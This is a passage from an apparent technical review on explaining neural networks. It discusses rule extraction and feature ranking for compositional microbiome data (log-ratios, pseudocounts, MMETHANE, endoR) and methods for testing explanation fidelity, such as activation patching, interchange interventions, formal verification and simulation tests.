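The rule "IF the first share is below 20% THEN ill" starts to apply when the third bacterium doubles, although the amount of the first has not changed. A network that receives only shares can't distinguish the last two rows, and neither can any rule about its inputs.

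The rule may still describe the network perfectly, but it doesn't show how much of the first bacterium there is. "Below 20%" means that the other bacteria together outnumber the first by more than four to one, which is true in both of the last two rows.

Because shares add up to 100%, rules that look different can also be equivalent. With three shares, "the third share is above 60%" and "the first two shares add up to less than 40%" are true of exactly the same samples. In *Decoding the reproductive microbiome*, Garach Vélez, Leonés-Baños and colleagues (2026) write that the fixed total also creates spurious negative correlations, which researchers can mistake for one bacterium displacing another.

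### Log-ratios

The ratio of the first bacterium to the second stays at 1 throughout the table, because dividing one share by another cancels the total. In 1982, the statistician John Aitchison built a method on the logarithms of such ratios, which make doubling a ratio and halving it changes of equal size (+0.69 and −0.69).

A rule over a ratio compares two bacteria. "IF ln(*x₁*/*x₂*) > 0 THEN ill" predicts illness when the first bacterium outnumbers the second, and no change in the third can affect the result. But a ratio doesn't show which of its two bacteria changed, and with 561 species there are 157,080 pairs to choose from.

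A popular way to avoid choosing pairs is the centred log-ratio, which compares each of the *d* shares with the geometric mean *G* of them all:

$$\mathrm{clr}(x_i) = \ln\frac{x_i}{G}, \qquad G = (x_1x_2\cdots x_d)^{1/d}$$

This only partly solves the problem. In the example, the first bacterium's centred log-ratio falls from −0.23 to −0.46 when the third doubles, because the doubling raises the geometric mean of the amounts. The shift is ln(2)/*d*, where *d* is the number of species, so with 561 species it would be only about 0.001. The shift becomes large again when many species change together.

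### Zeros

Most bacteria have a count of zero in most samples, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A count can be zero because the bacterium is absent or because it is too rare for the sequencing to detect. A bacterium that makes up one cell in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of producing none of 10,000 reads.

The usual remedy is to add a small number, called a pseudocount, to every value. Garach Vélez and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to do this, and whether a rule applies can depend on the pseudocount chosen. Suppose the first bacterium has a share of zero and the second has 1%. The ratio of the first to the second is about 1 to 100 with a pseudocount of 0.0001, and about 1 to 10,000 with 0.000001. The rule "IF the first is less than a thousandth of the second" therefore applies only with the smaller pseudocount.

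Lundborg and Pfister (2023), in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, predicted the body mass index of 4,581 people from the shares of 561 gut species, using a weighted sum of log-shares whose weights add up to zero. The weights depended strongly on the pseudocount. Each weight is supposed to describe the effect of gradually increasing a species, but the weights correlated more strongly with the effect of removing the species altogether (a rank correlation of −0.79) than with two measures of gradual change (0.37 and 0.32).

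*Leakage-aware machine learning reveals structured clinical and vaginal microbiome patterns* (2026) reports that its comparison of models hardly changed across pseudocounts of 0.5, 0.65 and 1. That is a narrow range, and stable accuracy doesn't guarantee that the same bacteria stay important.

Pseudocounts can produce an accurate rule about a bacterium that is absent from every sample. Austin and Korem simulated 50 samples with a positive label and 50 with a negative one. Ten bacteria appeared only in the positive samples, and one appeared in no sample. After they added a pseudocount and took centred log-ratios, the absent bacterium had values around −9.8 in the positive samples and −6.8 in the negative ones. The rule "IF the absent bacterium is below −8 THEN positive" would therefore be 100% accurate. The bacterium's transformed value depends only on the pseudocount and the sample's geometric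 mean, which differs between the groups.

The same thing happened with real data on 40 pregnancies. A *Blautia* species that sequencing had detected in only one sample became associated with preterm birth after the transformation. Austin and Korem defend using the transformed values for prediction, since they carry information about the sample as a whole, but warn against drawing conclusions about *Blautia*. A rule extracted from a network trained on these values could have perfect fidelity to the network and still mislead anyone who read it as a claim about the bacterium itself.

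### Rankings based on impossible samples

Many methods for ranking features change one input and leave the others alone. When the inputs are shares of a whole, this creates samples that can't exist, because the shares no longer add up to 100%. To calculate a Shapley value, for instance, software might keep the first share at 25% and take the other two from a person with 60% and 30%, for a total of 115%.

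Huang, Ailer and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Learning and Model Analysis with Compositional Data*, show how badly this can go wrong. Their example involves three shares and the function

$$f(x) = \frac{1-x_2-x_3}{1-x_3}$$

For any real sample, 1 − *x₂* − *x₃* equals *x₁* and 1 − *x₃* equals *x₁* + *x₂*. The function is therefore *x₁*/(*x₁* + *x₂*), the first bacterium's share of the first two, and the third is irrelevant. Huang and colleagues ranked the inputs by permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the samples and measures how much worse the predictions become. The scores were 0 for *x₁*, 29.0 for *x₂* and 24.7 for *x₃*. If the function had been written as *x₁*/(*x₁* + *x₂*), *x₃* would have scored 0. Two networks can thus agree on every possible sample and still have different rankings, because shuffling creates impossible samples, whose shares don't add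 up to 1, and the networks can disagree on those.

Permutation importance can also miss an input that matters. The function 10*x₁* + 10*x₂* equals 10(1 − *x₃*) on real samples, so *x₃* alone determines the output, but its permutation importance is 0.

Leaving out impossible samples doesn't fix the problem with assessing shares one at a time. Lundborg and Pfister point out that any share is fixed once all the others are known, so no share can add information to the rest. On the body mass index data, permutation importance also identified different species when they changed the regression method.

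The remedy is to specify what happens to every share. Huang and colleagues increase one share by a small percentage, rescale all the shares to add up to 100%, and measure the change in the output. For example, if the shares are 25%, 25% and 50%, raising the first by a tenth and rescaling gives 26.8%, 24.4% and 48.8%. In Huang and colleagues' own example, the method correctly gave *x₃* a score of zero, and *x₁* and *x₂* equal scores with opposite signs. Lundborg and Pfister also measure the effect of setting a share to zero and rescaling the rest, which needs no pseudocount. An analyst can make the same changes to the inputs of a trained network.

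Black-box rule extraction needs a similar correction. TREPAN draws each input independently, so nearly all its synthetic samples would have shares that don't add up to the whole. Rescaling would fix the total, but the samples could still combine bacteria that never occur together.

### Different transformations, different top bacteria

Even when the samples are possible, the ranking depends on how researchers transform the shares before training. In *Effects of data transformation and model selection on feature importance*, Karwowska, Aasmets and colleagues (2025) tested eight transformations on 24 data sets with more than 8,500 samples. They trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) and a regularised linear model (elastic net) to separate groups such as healthy and ill people, and ranked the bacteria by mean absolute SHAP value.

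Accuracy varied little between most transformations, although two kinds of log-ratio did worse. Replacing each share with 1 if the bacterium was present and 0 if it was absent worked about as well as using the shares. But for random forests, only about half of the top 25 bacteria under presence-absence were also in the top 25 under the other transformations. Models trained on abundances gave more weight to common gut bacteria, such as *Prevotella copri*, while those trained on presence-absence gave more weight to others, such as *Fusobacterium nucleatum*.

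For random forests, plain shares, their logarithms and their arcsine square roots gave almost identical top 25s. This is expected, because these transformations keep the samples in the same order, so a tree can split them in the same places. The close agreement also suggests that the 50% overlap for presence-absence isn't just noise from refitting the model. With elastic net, which uses the values and not only their order, plain shares agreed much less with the other transformations. Karwowska and colleagues didn't test deep networks, but these also use the values, so a deep network's ranking could change even between shares and their logarithms.

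As with the lender's retrained models, each ranking may be right about its own model without being a reliable list of disease markers.

The success of presence-absence data is encouraging for rules. A condition such as "IF this bacterium is present" doesn't start or stop applying just because another bacterium doubles, unless the change pushes a rare bacterium below the limit of detection. Short rules may also be enough, since models using the top 10 bacteria for recent antibiotic use, 25 for depression and 75 for body mass index performed about as well as models using all of them.

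### MMETHANE, a network made of rules

In *MMETHANE*, Dawkins and Gerber (2025) designed a neural network whose parameters translate directly into rules. It predicts a person's condition from the shares of different gut bacteria and the levels of metabolites, the small molecules that bacteria and the body produce.

The approach began with Bogart, Creswell and Gerber (2019), in *MITRE*, who linked changes in the microbiome over time to a person's health. *MDITRE* (2022) made the method faster by turning it into a network that standard training methods can handle. Its conditions have the form "the total share of group A during period T is above threshold Y". MMETHANE drops the time periods and adds metabolites. It has four layers:

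1. The first layer forms groups. Each bacterium is a point on a kind of map, with close relatives near each other, and each detector learns a centre and a radius. The detector adds up the shares *xᵢ* of the bacteria inside the circle. Here *uᵢ* is close to 1 inside the circle and close to 0 outside:

$$a = \sum_i u_i x_i$$

Metabolite detectors work in the same way on a map of chemical similarity, but average the metabolites' standardised levels.

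2. The second layer compares each result with a learned threshold *η*. The function *σ*(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *τ* shrinks during training until the detector is almost fully on or off:

$$g = \sigma\bigl((a-\eta)/\tau\bigr)$$

3. The third layer joins detectors with AND. The selector *zⱼ* is close to 1 if the rule uses detector *j* and close to 0 if not:

$$r = \prod_j \bigl(1 - z_j(1-g_j)\bigr)$$

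An unused detector contributes a factor of 1. A detector that the rule uses contributes 1 when on and 0 when off, so the rule applies only if every detector it uses is on.

4. The fourth layer combines the rules. Each rule has a selector *qₖ* and a weight *βₖ*:

$$P(\text{ill}) = \sigma\Bigl(\beta_0 + \sum_k q_k\beta_k r_k\Bigr)$$

In the last step, which Dawkins and Gerber call a weighted OR, each rule that applies multiplies the odds of illness by *e* to the power of *βₖ*, so a rule with a negative weight lowers the odds. A single rule that applies doesn't determine the answer, as it would in an ordinary OR.

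For a data set of 79 people with inflammatory bowel disease and 26 without it, MMETHANE learned two rules:

- IF the total share of 17 bacteria is above a threshold THEN divide the odds of disease by 300,000.
- IF the total share of four other bacteria is above a threshold AND the average level of tryptophan, 5-hydroxytryptophan and serotonin is above another THEN multiply the odds by 24.

The body makes serotonin from tryptophan via 5-hydroxytryptophan, so this is a sensible group. The weights are harder to take literally. If both rules apply, the odds still fall by a factor of 12,500, so the second rule matters mainly for people to whom the first doesn't apply. 105 people are far too few to support a factor of 300,000. The first rule probably separates the training data so well that little stopped its weight from growing.

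MMETHANE's rules are the model itself rather than being extracted from another network, so fidelity is hardly an issue, except that the thresholds are slightly soft.

### Six data sets

Dawkins and Gerber compared MMETHANE with lasso logistic regression, random forests, AdaBoost and an ordinary feedforward network. The six data sets concern breastfed and formula-fed infants, recurring *Clostridioides difficile* infection, surgical removal of the stomach, kidney failure and inflammatory bowel disease (two data sets). MMETHANE had the top score, or statistically tied for it, on five of the six when given both bacteria and metabolites, and on four when given metabolites alone.

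Most of the predictive accuracy came from metabolites. Adding bacteria rarely improved the predictions significantly, and in at least two data sets a few metabolites almost completely separated the groups. The comparison on bacteria alone is therefore a better test of how MMETHANE handles shares. On two data sets, no method predicted much from bacteria alone. On the other four, MMETHANE and the ordinary network each had the top score three times. The rules therefore seem to lose little accuracy, but there is no sign that they handle shares better than an ordinary network does.

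MMETHANE also did well on partly simulated data, especially with few samples, but that test favours it. Dawkins and Gerber chose which groups of metabolites to alter by drawing a centre and radius on MMETHANE's own map, and they took the size of the changes from rules MMETHANE had learned.

The rules also vary between runs. When Dawkins and Gerber matched the detectors from different runs on the same data, the average overlap (shared members divided by all members) was 0.52. Two groups of equal size with that overlap share about 68% of their members. Dawkins and Gerber recommend running the program about ten times and relying on what recurs.

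### Do summed shares avoid the problem?

A threshold on a summed share has the same weakness as a threshold on a single share. In the example with three bacteria, the combined share of the first two falls from 50% to 33.3% when the third doubles. A detector that requires their combined share to exceed 40% would switch off, even though the amounts of those two bacteria had not changed.

Summing does have two advantages. If one member of a group replaces another, the total stays the same, so the rule is less sensitive to which of several related bacteria a person carries. Zeros also cause no trouble, because an absent bacterium adds nothing to the sum.

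The log-ratio of two group totals keeps both advantages, and Lundborg and Pfister use it in some of their measures. Bacteria outside the two groups do not affect a rule such as "IF group A is more than twice as common as group B", and zeros matter only if a whole group is missing. MMETHANE's first layer could compute such ratios, but each detector would have to learn a second group, which would be hard with data sets of around 100 people. Until it does, it is safest to read an MMETHANE rule as comparing the group with everything else in the sample.

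### endoR

*Interpreting tree ensemble machine learning models with endoR* (Ruaud, Pfister and colleagues, 2022) extracts rules from random forests and boosted trees rather than building a new model. The method, endoR, collects the rules from all the trees and removes conditions that contribute little. It can repeat this on resampled data and keep only the rules that recur. It then measures how much each input and each pair of inputs improves the predictions, and draws the results as a network of bacteria.

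Ruaud and colleagues tested endoR on 2,147 real gut samples, to which they assigned an invented condition. The condition depended on nine bacterial groups and on which of four groups a person belonged to. In group a, for example, people had it only if both *Alistipes A* and a certain species of *Marvinbryantia* were present. A random forest predicted the condition with 85% accuracy, and endoR recovered the link between the two bacteria in group a. The link it found was to the genus *Marvinbryantia* instead of the species, because the forest had used the genus.

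endoR produced few false alarms in ten further tests with shuffled labels. It found no stable rules in six tests, one in each of three others, and nine in the last.

Ruaud and colleagues acknowledge that endoR does not explicitly account for the fixed total. Their test couldn't reveal any harm from this, because they defined the invented condition by thresholds on the shares themselves. Five of the nine thresholds were zero, where the rule depends only on whether the bacterium is present. If a real disease depended on the absolute amount of a bacterium, endoR could link the disease to other bacteria that had pushed that bacterium's share down.

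endoR preserves more than a ranking does, since it shows which bacteria act together and in which direction. But it summarises the rules as pairs, so a reader may have to reconstruct a condition that involves three or four bacteria. It also works only on trees. Applying it to a deep network would mean first training a forest to imitate the network and checking the forest's fidelity.

### Neurons named after bacteria

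Activation analysis of a microbiome network would try to identify what its hidden neurons respond to. *Modeling microbiome-trait associations with taxonomy-adaptive neural networks* (Jiang, Aton and colleagues, 2025) introduced MIOSTONE, a network whose design partly determines this in advance. Its layers follow the classification of living things, from species up through genera and families to the broadest groups. Each neuron stands for one group and receives input only from the groups it contains. During training, the network learns whether to treat a group as a whole or keep its members separate.

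The wiring makes these names more dependable than labels based on top-activating examples, but a name shows only where a neuron's information comes from. A neuron for a family of bacteria could respond to the family's total, to one species in it or to the balance between two genera. Jiang and colleagues also represent larger groups with more numbers, so one of their "neurons" can be several ordinary neurons with the same name.

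Because shares add up to a fixed total, the neurons' names are even less reliable. A neuron connected only to one family still receives different values when a bacterium outside that family doubles. An analyst can check how much this matters by doubling such a bacterium in a sample, rescaling the shares and comparing the neuron's activation before and after. The activation would stay the same if the neuron measures the ratio of two genera in the family, but would change if it measures the family's total share.

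## How can one test that an explanation matches what the network computes?

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation's outputs match the network's, usually on inputs that resemble the training data. An explanation can score well and still fail on other inputs, or match the network's outputs through different steps. Researchers therefore also test explanations on unfamiliar kinds of input, change activations inside the network to see whether the output responds as predicted, and sometimes prove that a rule has no exceptions.

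### Unfamiliar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether high fidelity carries over to new kinds of input, using small transformers trained to close brackets. The training data were 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to identify the most recent unclosed opening bracket. An attention head in its second layer does this by attending to a bracket at the current depth.

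The researchers simplified this head by keeping only the few dimensions of its queries and keys that captured the most variation on 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network disagreed with it much more often.

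The simplified head seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. A head that doesn't distinguish depth 4 from depth 6 still finds the right bracket if the sequence contains only one plausible candidate.

Another simplification made the head attend to a single position. The simplified network matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified network did slightly better. Studying only the simplified network would therefore have led an analyst to overestimate how well the original handles deeper nesting.

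The same problem appeared in larger transformers that predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head lowered agreement on the characters in these repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to be an induction head, the copying mechanism that researchers have also found in decompiled transformers. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code often indicates which bracket comes next.

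Friedman and colleagues suggest that choosing the dimensions from a wider range of inputs might narrow these gaps. It wouldn't always close them, because a dimension can be vital for rare inputs but contribute little to the overall variation. The experiments used small networks and simplified one head at a time, so we don't know how large the gaps would be in a large language model.

Testing on new inputs covers only the kinds of input that someone thought of. It also can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways, as the two networks for XOR do.

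### Ablation, patching and interchange

Grosse's XOR network is small enough to show how interventions work. Its output neuron switches on when *h₁* − *h₂* exceeds 0.5:

| Input | *h₁* (at least one) | *h₂* (both) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ablation holds a neuron at a fixed value, usually zero or its average, and the choice of value can change the conclusion. If *h₁* is held at zero, the network always outputs 0, but if it is held at its average of 0.75, the network outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that scores for circuits in language models are highly sensitive to such choices.

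Activation patching instead uses a value that the neuron takes on another input. If *h₂* gets its value from (1, 1) while the network processes (0, 1), the output changes from 1 to 0. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), an analyst stores an activation while a language model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and inserts it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

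An interchange intervention compares the result of a patch with what an explanation predicts. Suppose an analyst claims that *h₁* detects "*x₁* without *x₂*", and that the network outputs 1 if either this or "*x₂* without *x₁*" is true. The claim gives the right output for all four inputs. To test it, the analyst runs the network on (0, 0) but replaces the value of *h₁* with its value from (1, 1). Both conditions are false for both inputs, so the claim predicts 0, but the network outputs 1.

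There are 16 ways to pair an input with a source for *h₁*. The false claim predicts the network's output in ten of them, so its interchange accuracy is 62.5%. The correct explanation, "at least one input is 1", predicts the output in all 16.

Patching can also show whether an output needs both of two causes or only one of them, which the links in an attribution graph do not show. Breaking one cause removes the output if both are needed. If either is enough, the output remains when one is broken, and restoring one after both are broken brings it back. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that an analyst who only breaks parts one at a time will overlook the parallel parts of an OR-like circuit, and one who only restores them will overlook most of an AND-like circuit.

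### Do described neurons have the described effects?

Huang and colleagues audited GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found many errors. They also tested the descriptions by intervening on the neurons' values. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

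In every task tested, changing a single neuron failed to alter the model's behaviour as expected. This is weak evidence against the neuron descriptions, because other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the change.

Their tests on groups of neurons are more informative. They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and tasks that depend on them, such as naming a country's capital. For each concept, they patched the neurons whose descriptions matched it and scored best, then compared the effect with that of patching the same number of random neurons. On most tasks, the described neurons did about as well as the random ones. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words.

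In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the words most closely accounted for about 80% of the effect. The layer therefore contained neurons with the right effects, but the descriptions did not identify them. The test pools descriptions such as "two-digit numbers" and "numerical values related to quantity", which is a weakness because a neuron with a narrower role than the task requires could count against its description.

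### A patch that creates its own effect

Language models often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers also patch along a direction, leaving the rest of the activations alone. A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains the direction until patching it changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues show how this can mislead with a network that has three hidden activations:

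$$a = x, \qquad b = 0, \qquad c = x, \qquad \text{output} = 0a + 2b + c$$

The output equals *x*, which reaches it through *c*. The activation *a* has no effect on the output, and *b* is always zero. Suppose we patch a run with *x* = 1 from a run with *x* = 5, along the direction that mixes *a* and *b* equally. Because the runs differ in *a*, the patch raises both *a* and *b* by 2. The activations (*a*, *b*, *c*) become (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the *x* = 5 run, although neither *a* nor *b* normally carries *x* to the output.

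The team found a similar case in GPT-2 small. After reading that Mary and John went to the store and John gave a bottle of milk to someone, the model should answer "Mary". Patching from a sentence with the two names in the other order is meant to make it answer "John". The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name (in log-odds) each patch removed, and how often the patch made the model choose the wrong name. Removing more than 100% of the preference means that the average preference reversed.

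| What they patched | Preference removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| A trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part is the part that can't affect the layer's output, like *a* in the small network. Patching the whole MLP layer did not weaken the preference, so it is suspicious that patching one direction inside the layer removed almost half of it. Most of that effect disappeared when the disconnected part was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect, which suggests that the model uses it.

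In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and consider such cases ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. They also regard a direction that reverses only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can mislead because it falls by half if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2 starts with average odds of about 33 to 1 in this task, so removing 46.7% of that preference is a substantial change that leaves odds of about 6 to 1.

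Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it would reject *c* itself. By their calculation, the patched output is then only 1.8 instead of 5. However, their calculation also shortens the direction. If what remains is scaled back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 again. The misleading mix of *a* and *b* also gives 5, since all directions in this network have the same remaining part. The small network therefore can't be used to check whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the network's distinction between real and misleading directions artificial, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange their roles.

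Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment on recalling facts, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may not work for any other pair. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. Patching the whole component, as in the first row of the table, is another easy precaution.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

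Even a sound test can accept more than one explanation. Grosse's output neuron computes "*h₁* and not *h₂*", but "exactly one of *h₁* and *h₂* is on" also fits all four inputs, because *h₂* is never on without *h₁*. Patching in *h₁* from (0, 0) and *h₂* from (1, 1) separates the two explanations, because the network then outputs 0 while the second explanation predicts 1. But no input produces that combination of activations, so both explanations correctly describe the network's normal operation.

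Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons. They searched in two ways:

- They removed every possible combination of parts and kept each circuit that still computed XOR without the rest. There were 85. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
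- They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 ways of matching them with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The second number is more worrying, because only those 159 explanations had to pass interventions. Some of them match the same algorithm to different neurons, so there are fewer than 159 different accounts of how the network computes XOR.

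Networks with more neurons had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. Spare capacity may therefore be part of the cause, and a network trained on many tasks may have fewer alternatives per neuron.

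More recent studies have looked for the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large model contains so many possible circuits that some of them must produce almost the same result, and if the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference doesn't change it. The theorem shows that such circuits exist, but not how often a search would find them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured this by testing every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

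Replacing the examples an analyst chose with others that represent the same concept can also lead to a substantially different circuit, as *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes. This would be harmless if the circuits did the same thing in different parts of the network. A study cited in *Explanation Multiplicity* found circuits like that, but the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* itself were not interchangeable.

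Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions, and choose whichever is convenient. Someone who wants to predict a network's outputs can likewise choose between explanations that make the same predictions, but this is risky when the goal is to remove a behaviour by disabling the circuit behind it, since another circuit may still produce it.

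### Translations that fit any algorithm

An interchange intervention needs a translation between the network's activations and the variables of the explanation. In Grosse's network this is trivial, because *h₁* directly represents "at least one". Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their assumptions, if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, so the test cannot show which algorithm a network uses.

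The main assumptions are that each layer retains all the information about the input, can lead to any output, and has enough neurons. If a layer retains the whole input, a complicated translation can compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. The translation can then pick activations that make the network give whatever output the algorithm requires, so the translation performs all of the algorithm's computation.

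Their experiments suggest this is also a practical problem. They used the task with Mary and John, and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a small neural network as the translation, the algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. This accuracy was on held-out examples, so the translation had not just memorised its training data.

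In another task, however, which asks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% even with the flexible translation. Sutter and colleagues think the translation was too small for that algorithm. They also note that their theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

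Simple translations are much more informative. With only rotations of the activations and similar linear changes allowed, the algorithm for the names came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. During training, simpler and simpler translations became sufficient. An analyst should therefore choose a simple kind of translation in advance and also try it on an untrained network. But a linear translation will miss anything the network represents non-linearly, and there is good evidence that networks represent some concepts that way.

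### Proving that a rule has no exceptions

Tests can find exceptions to a rule, but only a proof can rule them out. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$N = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$$

The rule "IF *x₁* > 0.8 THEN *N* > 0" always holds, because the first term is then above 0.6 and the second is never above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6 instead, the rule has exceptions, such as (0.61, 0.99), where *N* is 0.41 − 0.49 = −0.08. The exceptions form a triangle that makes up 1.25% of the inputs the rule covers. Fifty random checks have about a 53% chance (0.9875⁵⁰) of missing the triangle, and it takes 239 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. With a threshold of 0.69, only about one covered input in 6,200 is an exception, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 18,600 checks.

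A verifier is a program that finds such exceptions or proves that there are none. One way is to consider separately each combination of neurons that can be on or off, as in the exact decision trees for ReLU networks. When *x₁* is above 0.6, the first neuron is always on, which leaves two cases:

- If the second neuron is off, *N* = *x₁* − 0.2, which is always above 0.4.
- If the second neuron is on, *N* = *x₁* − *x₂* + 0.3, which falls almost to −0.1 when *x₁* is just above 0.6 and *x₂* is 1.

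The second case shows that the rule fails. It also shows that 0.7 is the lowest threshold that works.

Within each case, the network is a weighted sum, so standard methods find its lowest value quickly. But the number of cases can grow as fast as the number of branches in those trees, which makes the check difficult. Narrow rules are easier to check than broad ones because they leave fewer neurons undecided.

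### Why there is no reliable shortcut

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that checking whether a rule always holds for a ReLU network is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, every false claim has a short disproof that a computer can check quickly. For a false rule, the disproof is an input that breaks it. "Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. So no method can check rules quickly on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

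The proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about a rule. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Wurm builds a network for the puzzle, using a few ReLU neurons to compute a function clip(*s*) that cuts off values below 0 and above 1:

1. Give each variable an input *x* between 0 and 1. Compute clip(2*x* − 1), which stands for "true", and clip(1 − 2*x*), which stands for "false". At least one of the two is always zero.
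2. For each clause, add the three matching values and clip the sum. The result is 0 if none of the three conditions is even partly true.
3. Add up the results for all *q* clauses, subtract *q* − 1, and apply ReLU. The output is 1 only if every clause has a result of 1.

The rule "IF all inputs are between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" fails if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause, because entering that choice as ones and zeros gives an output of 1. If no choice does, then for every possible input at least one clause has a result of 0, so the rule holds. A fast way to check rules would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a fast way to solve it.

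The result also holds for M-of-N rules, for rules that test weighted sums, and for networks of on-or-off neurons with weights of −1, 0 and 1. It concerns the hardest cases, so a verifier can still work well on many real networks, such as the small controllers that Chang and colleagues checked. For circuits, *Certified Circuits* mentions work by Hadad and colleagues (2026), who use verification to certify that a circuit remains faithful when the input changes slightly. Such a guarantee covers only a small region around each input.

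Checking is easier for some designs, such as neural additive models, which have a separate network for each input and add up the networks' outputs. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that when each input has only a few possible values, it is easy to check whether certain input values guarantee such a model's prediction. A program can find the worst value for each input separately and add up the results. With continuous inputs, the problem is coNP-hard again.

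### What a proven rule covers

A proof covers every input that meets the rule's conditions, including unrealistic ones, so a rule could fail the check because of a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Some restrictions that exclude such inputs are easy to add. For example, requiring bacterial shares to add up to 100% adds one linear equation. But the analyst may need a second network to judge whether a combination of bacteria, or an image, is realistic.

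An explanation guaranteed to hold only for realistic inputs can be much harder to compute than one guaranteed for all inputs, even though its guarantee is weaker. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. Finding a set of pixels that guarantees the tree's answer, and from which no pixel can be removed, takes polynomial time. The task becomes NP-hard if the guarantee has to hold only for realistic images and a neural network determines which images are realistic.

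A set of proven rules may also describe a network incompletely. Wurm shows that unless a ReLU network's numerical output is constant, no finite set of rules whose THEN parts restrict the output to certain values can fully determine it, because some slightly different network always obeys the same rules. This matters less for a classifier, because a finite set of rules can completely determine its labels.

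Finally, a verifier can only check conditions that a computer can evaluate, such as "*x₁* > 0.8". It cannot check "the photograph shows a bed". Replacing that condition with "the filter labelled 'bed' is on" makes a proof possible in principle, but the proof then establishes a rule about the filter rather than about beds.

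## Do rules and neuron descriptions help people predict what a network will do?

An explanation can match a network perfectly and still be useless to people who misread it. Ras and colleagues rated rule extraction highly for interpretability by judging its format, not by testing it with people.

### Simulation tests

In a simulation test, people study explanations of a network and then predict its outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two kinds, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. In forward simulation, people predict the output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the network's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an altered version of that input.

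In a simulation test, people predict the network's output, and their predictions can be checked against what it actually outputs. Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't measure how well they can predict the network. An explanation can be convincing because it agrees with what the reader already believes about the task, even if the network works differently.

A careful test of whether explanations help people predict a network includes as many of the network's errors as correct answers, so that naming the right label scores only 50%. Otherwise, people can score well without using the explanation. For example, NeSyFOLD's rules for bedrooms and bathrooms matched the network on 93% of test images, but someone who ignored the rules and named the room would match it on about 97%, because that was the network's accuracy.

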